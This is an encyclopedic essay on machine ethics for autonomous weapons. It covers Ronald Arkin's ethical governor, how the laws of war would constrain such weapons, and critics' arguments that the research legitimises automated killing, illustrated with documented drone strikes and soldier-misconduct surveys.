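# Machine ethics for military robots and the objection that it legitimises automated killing

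## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and machine ethics

Machine ethics for military robots is a field of engineering research, dating from the mid-2000s, that aims to develop weapons that can check their own use of force against the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law. Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Institute of Technology roboticist whose research programme is the best known in the field, argues that such weapons could wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers do. Critics reply that this research helps make automated killing respectable and shifts attention from whether to automate force to how to do it.

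In July 2006 the camera of a US Predator, a remotely piloted armed drone, showed a large group of Taliban fighters standing in rows on open ground. US forces considered attacking them. After long observation they concluded that the men were in a cemetery, probably burying fighters killed in a coalition operation earlier that day, and held their fire. OODA Loop (2006), a security news digest, carried the military's admission on 13 September, after an NBC correspondent had published the picture. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the military put the group at more than 100 insurgents and gave no reason for holding fire except that coalition forces hold themselves to a higher moral standard than their enemies. In NBC News' *U.S. passes up chance to strike Taliban*, intelligence officers counted about 190 men and said they did not attack because their orders forbade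 strikes on cemeteries. One of them, Lt. Col. David Morrison, called the outcome frustrating because the men "lived to fight another day".

Other mourners were not spared. The monitoring group Airwars records that up to three missiles struck a funeral in Makeen, in Pakistan's South Waziristan, and lists US forces as the suspected attacker. Between 18 and 50 civilians died, reportedly including ten children. The presumed target, the Pakistani Taliban leader Baitullah Mehsud, either escaped or was never there.

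In the case of the Afghan cemetery, officers watching a screen decided whether to fire. If software aboard the aircraft had to make that decision with nobody watching, someone would have to work out beforehand how it should treat fighters in a graveyard. Engineers such as Arkin have tried to do this. Their critics doubt that anyone should, partly because doing it well might make it easier to hand the decision over to software.

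### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. This is in substance the US Department of Defense's 2023 definition, which DefenseScoop (2023) printed in full. It includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, if they need no further input to fire. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar definition. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), the weapon's sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a stored target profile.

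Autonomous weapons select their own targets, unlike three other kinds of system. The Predator of 2006 was a remotely piloted drone, and its crew chose what to aim at and whether to shoot. A homing missile steers itself after launch, but towards a target that a person has already picked. The Pentagon calls such a weapon semi-autonomous, meaning that it can engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Software that recommends targets may sift a great deal of imagery and put a building at the top of a list, but an officer still decides whether to fire. A hurried officer may approve the list with hardly a glance, which is a serious worry.

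Weapons that meet the definition existed before the debate about them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters from the early 1990s. The article also shows that a weapon's classification depends heavily on how a military uses it. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each attack. Used that way, the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon, though a change of orders and settings could make it autonomous.

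Some borderline cases are also hard to classify. If a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, the tanks may have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive twenty minutes later. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether a person has selected those targets. A Russian strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 raises a similar difficulty. Outlook India reports that investigators for *The New York Times* concluded that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that software then chose the exact point of attack, apparently some propane tanks. Whether that weapon was autonomous depends on whether the target was the petrol station or the propane tanks.

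None of this is settled in law. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported that the states that met in Geneva in November 2026 gave themselves two years to draft an international instrument but did not agree to make it binding.

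### The rules that such a weapon would have to follow

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, and never civilians as such. A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 mistakenly killed ten members of a family. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) quotes a source who attributed such incidents almost always to "an intelligence assessment problem", in which the weapon works but the people who fire it are wrong about whom they are attacking. Engineers call the recognition task discrimination. It depends mostly on facts, which may be very hard to get, but some cases also need interpretation, such as that of a farmer who carries ammunition for the insurgents on one afternoon.

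Military necessity requires that force serve a legitimate military purpose. An army could meet this requirement by blowing up a bridge that carries enemy supplies, but not by burning the houses of a village that the enemy has left for good. Lt. Col. Morrison's complaint about the funeral was in effect an argument from necessity, since the men in the picture could be expected to attack again. Judging necessity is largely a matter of predicting whether an action will achieve its purpose, such as weakening the enemy, but deciding whether that purpose is legitimate is a value judgement.

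The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. In 2010 the CIA had a chance to kill Sirajuddin Haqqani, the head of an insurgent network in Pakistan, but did not fire because women and children were nearby, according to US and Pakistani officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA drones may be avoiding Pakistani civilians* (2011). The law may not have been the only motive, as civilian deaths had already caused a powerful backlash in Pakistan. But the CIA still had to weigh the harm to the people near Haqqani against the advantage of killing him, as proportionality requires. The two have no common unit, so even someone who knew exactly how many bystanders would die and what Haqqani would do if he lived would have to judge whether the deaths were too many.

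Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given operation. They can be stricter than the law. Fighters attending a funeral are still lawful targets, and if the officers who spoke to NBC News were right, an order about places protected the men in the photograph. A retired colonel, Jack Jacobs, explained that the rules generally prohibited attacks on a religious site such as a cemetery or a mosque, but not on a religious gathering. They might have allowed an attack on the same men praying in an ordinary field. Applying such a rule takes little more than a good map. But commanders could waive it for a valuable enough target, and they had waived their rules that June to kill Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaida in Iraq. They did not know who else was in the house, and three women died with him.

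Proportionality consists entirely of weighing values, and the waiver brings that weighing back into the rules of engagement. Distinction and necessity depend on it less. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, groups distinction and proportionality as principles that are fundamentally hard to turn into constraints on a machine, but the difficulties differ. Better sensors would help a machine with distinction, such as telling a rifle from a shovel, but not with the proportionality judgment of how many lives a commander is worth.

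### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is research that tries to make machines act on moral or legal rules. It is distinct from the ethics of how people should build and use machines. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed the field in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, with some funding from the Swiss defence department. They found 49 papers describing 48 machines that included some ethics, at least in design.

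In 2006, the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four classes. An ethical-impact agent affects people's lives by doing its job, like an assembly-line robot that puts a worker out of work. An implicit ethical agent, such as an autopilot that lands passengers safely, behaves acceptably because its designers took precautions, but its software does not refer to ethics. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical premises in its programming to reach decisions. A full ethical agent can make ethical judgements and justify them. At present only humans belong in this class, in part because they have consciousness and free will.

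The distinction between implicit and explicit machine ethics matters most for weapons, and behaviour alone may not reveal it. Two drones might both hold their fire over a cemetery for different reasons. Engineers have blocked out certain coordinates on the first drone's map. The second has a general rule against attacking burial sites, classifies the ground below as one, and applies the rule. The difference shows when circumstances change, for example when people start a new cemetery that is not on any map. Arkin's ethical governor is a system of the second kind. This software component checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules, then permits, alters or blocks it. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that it is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

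Scholars differ slightly on what Moor's third class, explicit agents, requires. Dennis and Fisher interpret it to mean that an agent should be able to justify its choices, while Tolmeijer and colleagues mention justification only for full agents. The difference has some practical importance for weapons because investigators of a wrongful killing would want to know which rule the software applied and to what information. A machine that was explicit only in the weaker sense might leave no such account.

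Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in their book *Moral Machines* (2009), rate machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. At the bottom of both is operational morality, where designers and users do all the moral thinking, as with a gun that has a childproof catch. At the top is full moral agency. Functional morality covers the wide range in between, including machines that merely keep within acceptable limits while running on their own and machines that can assess some of the morally significant aspects of what they do. A machine can rate high on one scale and low on the other. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and hardly any moral sensitivity, while a program that Nallur describes, which advises nurses on whether to try again when a patient refuses an antibiotic, has some sensitivity but cannot act. An armed robot with a working governor would need a fair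 amount of both. The term "functional morality" is useful because it does not imply that the robot understands anything.

Engineers can build ethics into a machine from the top down, from the bottom up, or by combining the two. In top-down design, they translate an ethical theory or code into instructions. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield did this with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Every few seconds, their robot simulated the results of its planned action, and their program gave the heaviest penalty to results in which a human came to harm. Such a system follows its instructions even when they contain mistakes, and Nallur observes that a single typing error could reverse the robot's priorities. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples or rewards. Its designers do not have to choose a theory, but they still have to decide what to reward. The nurses' adviser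 is a hybrid, whose designers started with established principles of medical ethics and had the program derive more exact rules from training cases.

The laws of war suit the top-down approach because states have already written them down and because a military will want to know in advance what its weapon cannot do. A constraint, in the programmer's sense, specifies what must never happen, and if the software respects it, those events are mathematically impossible. This guarantee applies only to the software's representation of the world. If the software misidentifies a wedding party as a column of fighters, the weapon can kill the guests without violating any constraint.

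The dispute over military robots concerns ethics that engineers program into a machine, which is one of three meanings of "engineering ethics". The phrase most often refers to the professional ethics of engineers, such as whether to accept a weapons contract or what to do about a fault that an employer would like to hide. An engineer who refuses on grounds of conscience to work on weapons never has to consider what ethics to program into them. The phrase can also refer to the ethical design of a product, the subject of BS 8611, a British standard for robots that Dennis and Fisher mention. For example, a designer might make a drone operator's display show nearby schools, although the display itself applies no moral rule.

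### Critical theory, STS and the word "legitimate"

Moral philosophers usually ask whether an act or a rule is right, such as whether a machine may fire on particular people. Critical theorists, who work in a tradition that goes back to Max Horkheimer and the Frankfurt School of the 1930s, ask who gains from a technology, who had the power to frame the question about it, and what that framing leaves out. For example, someone who asks how a drone can comply with proportionality has already taken for granted the drone, the war and the list of targets. Critical theorists are wary of expertise that refines the means and leaves the ends for others to decide, and many of them see weapons engineering as a clear example.

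Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people do technical work, including their budgets, laboratories and test procedures, and how that work and society shape each other. Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, is a good model. It traces greater accuracy to the efforts and interests of particular engineers and armed services, rather than to a natural direction of progress. An STS scholar studying an "ethical" weapon would ask who paid for it, who decided what counted as passing the test, and what happened to the researchers' caveats when people outside the laboratory used the result.

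Inquiries like these can show how a weapon came to seem acceptable, but they cannot by themselves show that it is unacceptable. Legitimation is the process through which people come to accept a practice as rightful, whereas a practice is legitimate, in the moral sense, if it really is rightful. European gentlemen long accepted duelling as an honourable way to settle a quarrel, but most people would now deny that it was ever legitimate. Surveys, official statements and procurement records are evidence of legitimation, but judging whether a practice is legitimate requires a moral argument.

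The legitimation objection holds that giving weapons ethical reasoning helps make automated killing acceptable. This is primarily a claim about what people come to believe, and Arkin could accept it and still continue his research. If robots that obey the laws of war would in fact spare civilians, helping the public to accept them would do good. A critic who uses the claim to oppose the research needs a further moral premise, either that automated killing is wrong even when it goes to plan, or that the research makes it look safer and more lawful than it is.

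## The case for building robots that obey the laws of war

In a small project for the US Army, Arkin developed his reasons for expecting robots that obey the laws of war to spare civilians. His reasons are based as much on how soldiers behave as on what robots can do.

### A grant from the US Army

In 2006 Arkin proposed a project to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM, or $290,000, according to HistoryNet. He planned to survey opinion about lethal robots in the first year, design software to restrain them in the second, and build and test a prototype in the third. He called the proposal "a hard sell", and when he brought up robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting, he was surprised that nobody ridiculed him. The grant was far smaller than his earlier ones from the Department of Defense, which he thought might reflect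 the department's level of enthusiasm for the subject. He also said that such projects receive little or no feedback once they are finished. In a 2014 slide presentation, *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, he noted that reducing ethical violations still did not appear among the military's motives for robotics.

This evidence suggests that the Army made little effort to find moral cover. But when Georgia Tech announced the project, it promised "a fundamental contribution toward the deployment of intelligent robotic weaponry", so the university at least did not present the work as neutral about whether such weapons should exist.

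Arkin and his student Lilia Moshkina ran an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes the typical respondent as a man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots. Only 11% of respondents were women. Even this group preferred a human soldier to a robot under a soldier's control, and liked an autonomous robot least. About 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life. But 59% thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an unethical order, which gave some support to the software Arkin later designed and tested in simulation.

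### Arkin's argument

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues from human failings to the need for better machines. His reasoning comes down to four claims:

1. Soldiers break the laws of war at a substantial rate, even after training.
2. Fear, anger, revenge and stress are main causes of this.
3. Engineers can make a machine that lacks these emotions comply with the law at least as well as soldiers do.
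4. If they can, they should build it, because fewer civilians would die.

He also assumes that wars will continue and that armies will use autonomous robots in them whatever he does.

Arkin is convinced that robots can behave better than soldiers, but he does not expect perfection. He admits that it is too early to tell whether his project will succeed, and he lists the recognition of combatants among the "daunting problems" that remain. His claim is weaker than the one the writer Paul Scharre attributes to him in a passage that the campaign group Article 36 quotes at the start of *War criminality* (2022). Scharre sums up Arkin's view as being that robots could be programmed never to break the laws of war. The group is answering people who infer that any ban on such weapons would be morally counterproductive.

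Ronald Arkin gives six reasons for optimism about military robots. A robot needs no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of the target. It can carry sensors that see through walls. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It need not be angry or afraid. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the US cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, and the soldiers might behave better if they knew this.

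Some of these are not reasons to make a weapon autonomous. The crew of a remotely piloted drone are also out of danger, so they can wait before firing, and they can use the same sensors. A camera could record soldiers' crimes without being mounted on a weapon. Only autonomy can remove the person who decides whether to fire, so Arkin's case for it depends on showing that this person does a great deal of harm.

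### How often soldiers break the rules

Arkin's main evidence is an Army survey, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). Between late August and early October 2006, an Army team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, says that this was the first of the team's studies to examine ethical behaviour, and that commanders in Iraq had requested this so that the military could improve its training.

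The table separates the survey findings that Arkin uses into what troops said they had done, opinions they held, and predictions of what they would do.

| Type of answer | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Had hit or kicked a non-combatant, or damaged or destroyed Iraqi property, when it was not necessary | about 10% |
| Conduct | Said that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | just under 10% |
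| Attitude | Agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% |
| Attitude | Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% of soldiers, 38% of marines |
| Attitude | Would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information | well over a third |
| Prediction | Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% of soldiers, 60% of marines |

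The finding that 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants does not show that 10% had killed someone unlawfully, because a marine who needlessly smashed a door counts the same as one who beat a non-combatant. The attitudes are more alarming, but holding them is not a war crime. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* went further and said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreatment. The true share could also be higher, since people may hide their worst acts even in an anonymous survey.

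Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans. All the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had either seen atrocities or taken part in murdering non-combatants. He calls these numbers staggering, but they combine witnesses with participants, and a single massacre can have a hundred witnesses.

The evidence is enough to show that soldiers break the rules more often than an army should tolerate. But a comparison with robots would require knowing how often soldiers' use of force results in a wrongful killing, and neither study measured that.

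Military officials responded to the 2006 survey by revising training to put more weight on battlefield ethics, according to the Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine. It also reported that the survey team believed shorter tours or longer breaks between them would help troops recover. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) gave Congress further plans for ethics training. Arkin doubts that training is enough, because 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do, even though they had received some training. But that could equally mean that the training was poor.

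### Fear, anger and the Apache recording

The survey links misconduct to emotion. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels of anger, and troops who had lost a team member committed more violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* adds that misconduct became more frequent as stress increased. These findings fit Arkin's view, but a correlation can't prove it. Troops on the most dangerous streets may have been angrier and also more often in situations where misconduct could occur.

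Arkin's best-known example, discussed in his 2007 technical report *Governing Lethal Behavior*, is a gun-camera recording from an Apache helicopter in Iraq. The crew fire on three men they take to be insurgents. One is visibly wounded, but a voice tells the gunner to hit him anyway, and the gunner does. The laws of war protect a fighter whose wounds have put him out of action, as long as he does not keep fighting or try to escape. Arkin suggests that a robot with this rule in its software would have refused to shoot.

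Perhaps it would, but the case is an odd illustration of how emotion affects judgement. The crew's words are brief and procedural, and suggest neither panic nor rage. The gunner fires because someone tells him to. A robot would prevent this sort of killing only if nobody could overrule it, but Arkin's own design lets two people together override a refusal.

His list of the causes of war crimes raises the same difficulty. It includes revenge, frustration and pleasure in killing, but also poor training, a high turnover of commanders, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. A robot will not seek revenge, but an officer can still give it an unclear order, and a government that wants a high body count can use it to produce one.

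Many civilians die because of mistakes rather than crimes. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, cite the analyst Larry Lewis's finding that misidentification accounted for close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. Fear can make a soldier mistake a farmer for a gunman, but so can a poor image or a false tip. Machines might reduce these mistakes, though mostly because of their sensors and processing speed rather than their lack of fear.

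Arkin's account of human failings includes soldiers' failure to fire at the enemy, which violates no law. He cites the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15% of 400 men interviewed about the Second World War had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned whether Marshall had the data to support this. But if soldiers are even somewhat reluctant to kill, a machine without emotions would lack that reluctance as well as their anger.

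### Killing without passion

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Neil Renic, who works on the ethics of war, think that Arkin and others have identified only part of the problem. They accept that soldiers commit atrocities out of hatred and panic. But some of the worst killing in modern history was calm and well organised, and they argue that autonomous weapons are more likely to encourage this kind of killing than to prevent it.

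Renic and Schwarz's first example is the Second Boer War, in which British forces swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot, with a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared away civilians as they went. In the Nazi camps, the SS sorted prisoners by coloured triangles. In Vietnam, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which rewarded units for killing anyone who might be an enemy. Renic and Schwarz use these extreme cases to identify a process that also operates, much less severely, in other wars. They do not claim that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

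In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Kelman proposed that three things weaken people's inhibitions against violence. Authorisation means someone in authority approves the killing, so those who carry it out feel the decision is not theirs. Routinisation breaks the work into small tasks, so people attend to doing each one properly and seldom ask what it is for. Dehumanisation strips the victims of their standing as persons, and Kelman thought it eventually did something similar to the perpetrators.

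Renic and Schwarz identify three problems with autonomous weapons. Operators tend to defer to a computer whose workings they do not understand, which gives the machine a kind of authority. Programmers, commanders and operators each do part of the job, so none of them has to face the whole of it. The software represents a person as a pattern in data and attacks when the pattern matches closely enough. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) takes up this argument and adds a worry about "moral deskilling", in which people lose the ability to make moral judgements because they no longer practise making them.

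The history shows fairly convincingly that removing passion does not remove atrocity, but it is harder to show that removing passion makes atrocity more likely. In the Boer War, in Vietnam and above all in the Nazi camps, leaders had adopted policies that endangered innocent people or set out to kill them. A robot that could tell combatants from civilians would have refused to shoot a Vietnamese farmer for wearing black clothes. But someone has to define "combatant" for the robot. A commander under pressure for a body count could define it broadly, and there would be no reluctant conscripts to miss on purpose.

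The evidence from the US drone programme, Renic and Schwarz's most recent case, is also mixed. President Obama later said that the programme's machinery had become "too easy" and that he had needed to remind people that it was not target practice. Yet Renic and Schwarz acknowledge in a note that many accounts describe drone killing as intimate and psychologically hard on the crews, and that the dehumanising happened mainly among policymakers.

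If their argument is sound, Arkin cannot infer from robots' lack of anger that robots will commit fewer crimes. Robots might reduce the crimes that soldiers commit against orders but make it easier for a government to order crimes. That would be a strong reason to keep robots from a brutal regime, but it would not show that a state that wanted to obey the law would kill more civilians with robots than with soldiers.

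### Heller and the imaginary soldier

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks critics compare robots with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his temper. According to Heller (2023), decades of psychological research show that real people in dangerous and uncertain situations do none of this reliably. He concluded that it was "only a matter of time" until autonomous weapons complied with the law better than soldiers ever have or ever will.

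Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that no critic they know of thinks soldiers are mostly good. The laws of war were made by flawed people for flawed people, and in their view machines do not fit into them, because a machine does not understand what a life is worth or what a violent death is. They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with imaginary machines. Real targeting systems rely on patchy data and prioritise speed. They cite Project Maven, a US system that nominates targets and whose users may approve as many as 80 an hour. Maven is not autonomous when used this way, but it suggests what armies want from the technology.

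They are particularly effective against Heller's evidence for machine vision, some of which came from companies with products to sell. One figure, of nearly 95% certainty in detecting weapons, came from a promotional video for a scanner designed for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Even if the figure is accurate, most of the people such a scanner picks out could be unarmed. Suppose that it is right about 95% of people, armed or unarmed, and that 10 people in a crowd of 1,000 carry guns. It will pick out nine or ten of the gunmen and about 50 of the 990 unarmed people, so roughly five in six of those it picks out will be unarmed. Soldiers may do no better, since one of the human biases Heller lists is neglect of base rates, which here means ignoring how rare gunmen are in the crowd.

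Heller's rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), accepts that corporate claims deserve suspicion. Heller argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon only where the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would, and that the state must prove this. He thinks weapons may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but may take decades to meet it in dense cities, if they ever do. He accepts that machines make unpredictable errors, provided they make fewer errors than soldiers, and asks whether the difference between a machine's error and a soldier's would matter to a dead civilian.

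The legal scholar Marta Bo, who also replied to Heller, had objected that nobody can make this comparison without good statistics on human errors in targeting. Heller calls the concern legitimate but answers that psychological experiments and records of how accurately soldiers shoot fill some of the gap. He also argues that armies can train machines in more situations than soldiers, who have to eat and sleep and cannot experience a realistic fear of death in an exercise. He answers the objection that a battlefield will always contain something the training left out by saying that this is equally true of soldiers. But soldiers and machines seem to differ in an important way, because a fault in a machine's software is likely to be present in every copy, while the others in a soldier's unit may not share his misreading of a new situation.

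Heller is right to press his critics on whether they would accept a robot that killed fewer civilians. Schwarz and Renic do not give a clear answer. At one point they describe autonomous machines as "intrinsically evil as instruments of killing", which would mean that no number of lives saved could justify using them, but they spend much of their reply arguing that the machines will not work. Heller says that his own position, unlike theirs, is a prediction that could turn out to be false, though it would be easier to test if he gave a date for it. He has also become more cautious, and by 2025 he claimed only that machines might do better in many situations.

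If Heller's argument is sound, a weapon that would save lives cannot be ruled out merely because it is not human. This gives limited support to Arkin's programme, because Heller expects machines to succeed first where there are the fewest civilians, and a weapon that hunts submarines in an empty ocean may comply with the law without any ethics programmed into it.

### Whether an obedient robot would wrong the people it kills

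The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that a robot that obeyed the law perfectly and killed only enemy combatants might still wrong them. He draws on a Vietnam-era essay by Thomas Nagel, which holds that even enemies must treat each other as persons. An attacker should be able to see the attack as a response to the person being attacked and to what that person is doing. A soldier who shoots at an enemy machine-gunner can see it that way. If a robot selects the gunner, no human may ever have considered him, and the robot cannot respect anyone.

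One reply is that the officer who sent the robot has made the decision. Whether this is right depends on what sort of thing an autonomous weapon is. Sparrow describes a spectrum from anti-personnel mines, which "decide" when to explode, to human beings. If the robot is like a mine, whoever deployed it does the killing, without knowing whom it will kill. If it is more like a soldier, the officer is further from the killing, and something that cannot respect people has taken his place.

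In a 2016 reply, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argued that this argument would also rule out weapons that most people accept. The crew of a high-altitude bomber and the people who launch a cruise missile do not consider their victims as individuals either. They added that it would be strange if respect required an army to send soldiers when robots would kill fewer civilians.

Both men later looked for a better explanation of the objection. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, ask whether autonomous weapons raise any moral worry that long-distance weapons guided by people do not. They suggest that soldiers on opposing sides have a kind of contract. Each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth, and a commander cannot pass this permission on to a robot. On this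 account, the objection doesn't apply to the bomber, since its crew are human however high they fly. But the contract is doubtful, because no army has asked its soldiers whether they consent to being shot by people but not by machines, and a conscript may not have consented to anything.

If either version is sound, killing by robot wrongs lawful targets, however well the robot complies with the law. Armies might still be justified in using robots, because civilians' claim not to be killed at all seems weightier than a combatant's claim to be killed by a person. Heller counts Sparrow as a "soft" deontologist, who believes the wrong is real but would change his mind about using robots if they proved better at sparing people. On this reading, robots would have to be better than soldiers, not just as good, to justify their use.

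Arkin's comparison also leaves out mercy. It covers only breaches of the law, so a soldier gets no credit for sparing an enemy he could lawfully have shot. Heller doesn't consider this much of a loss, because he thinks sparing lawful targets has unintended consequences that tend to make war less humane. Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany disagree that legal compliance decides the matter. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), they make an argument against autonomous weapons that they say applies whether or not the machines can outperform people.

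### Sparing one's own soldiers

Arkin's main concern is civilians. McNally (2014), in *Seeking the ethical robot*, reports that Arkin told a meeting of Army scientists that non-combatant casualties were "the bottom line" of his talks. But Arkin also describes how war harms the soldiers who fight it. In 2007, 115 US soldiers killed themselves, up from 102 the year before. Later writers have used this harm to soldiers as a separate argument for autonomous weapons.

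In *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen builds on Bradley Strawser's 2010 argument that an army fighting a just war should not expose its troops to unnecessary risk, and so should use remotely piloted drones where it can. Riesen extends this reasoning to psychological and moral risks. A drone pilot is safe from enemy fire but may still suffer psychologically from killing, or do something wrong. An autonomous weapon could protect the pilot from these risks as well. Riesen limits the argument to just wars and to weapons that reliably follow the law. He adds that machines might eventually allow armies to fight with non-lethal force, which would reduce the danger to enemy soldiers and civilians too.

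The claim about moral risk is the weakest. If a robot kills the wrong person, the pilot it replaced has done nothing wrong, but the commander who sent it and the engineers who tested it may have. Autonomy might only move the risk from the pilot to other people. It could still reduce the total risk if the robot made fewer mistakes, but then the argument depends on Arkin's unproved comparison.

Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Renic and Schwarz quote, suggest that autonomous weapons can relieve troops of "the burden of killing" and of the risk of moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something one believes to be wrong. They say this holds even if the software cannot solve complex ethical puzzles. That makes the benefit easier to achieve, but it also means the benefit is not a reason to make the robots ethical. A weapon that could not tell a soldier from a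 child might spare its operators just as much distress, at least until they learned what it had done.

If these arguments are sound, they give an army a reason to have machines do the killing instead of its own people, though it has to weigh that reason against any added danger to civilians. They don't particularly support programming ethics into those machines. Renic and Schwarz would add that the distress is useful, because people who find killing hard to bear have a reason to stop.

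Keeping its own side safe may also affect how often a country fights. In Arkin's opinion survey, 69% of respondents believed that robots would make it easier to start wars. They could be wrong, but Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers "under comparable circumstances" doesn't account for the possibility of more wars. If robots halved civilian deaths per operation but a government launched three times as many operations, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

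## How Arkin's ethical governor decides whether to fire

In 2009 Arkin finished a prototype of the ethical governor with the students Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. It ran in MissionLab, their laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. The governor is one of four parts of a larger design. The others are constraints built into the robot's ordinary behaviour, an "ethical adapter" that switches off weapons after a mistake, and a "responsibility advisor" that requires people to accept responsibility before a mission begins.

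### A check between the controller and the weapon

The name refers to James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine's speed within safe limits but did not drive the engine. In Arkin's design, a program separate from the governor, the behavioural controller, flies the aircraft, searches for targets and proposes each action. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the governor as largely a "bolt-on component" between the control system and the actuators, the parts of the robot that move or fire.

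P is the set of all responses the robot could make in a given situation, such as turning, climbing or releasing a bomb. Some of those responses are lethal, and each lethal response is either ethical or unethical. The governor must ensure that the robot never carries out an unethical lethal response. When the controller proposes one, the governor substitutes an acceptable alternative or the "null response", which in the prototype means that the robot resumes its mission. The permissible responses are therefore all the non-lethal ones and the ethical lethal ones. A robot that never fired would satisfy this condition, so the reasons for attacking must come from elsewhere, and in Arkin's design they are among the coded rules.

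Arkin's 2009 book defines a lethal response as ethical if it satisfies a set of constraints derived from the laws of war and the rules of engagement (quoted in Briggs, 2010, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of class slides on the book). These constraints must cover every situation that the robot can discern. "Ethical" therefore means only "consistent with the coded rules", and the quality of those rules is left to the people who write them.

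### A rule as the software stores it

The software stores each rule as a record with several fields. The record below is the one that matters in the cemetery scenario.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the cemetery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Activity | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
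| Brief description | A label for the operator | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The rule in ordinary language | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Logical form | The condition that the software tests | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The descriptions are for people, and the software tests only the logical form. In this record, the description protects cultural property, but the formula protects anything close to cultural property, including a group of enemy fighters. The formula is stricter, so the mismatch does no harm to civilians, but an operator who had read only the description would not know what the robot was going to do.

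The origin of a rule affects who can change it. Arkin's design keeps the laws of war in long-term memory, where any change needs two people's permission, and each mission's rules of engagement in short-term memory. The prototype treats the cemetery rule as law, but officers told NBC News that only orders protected the men at the real funeral. If so, the programmers had turned a policy that a commander could waive into permanent law.

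Before the governor can apply its formulas, a module called the evidence generator must turn sensor readings, maps and other information into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area where the robot may attack) or "the target is near a medical facility". The software updates these statements each time the controller proposes a response, so fighters who left the cemetery would lose its protection.

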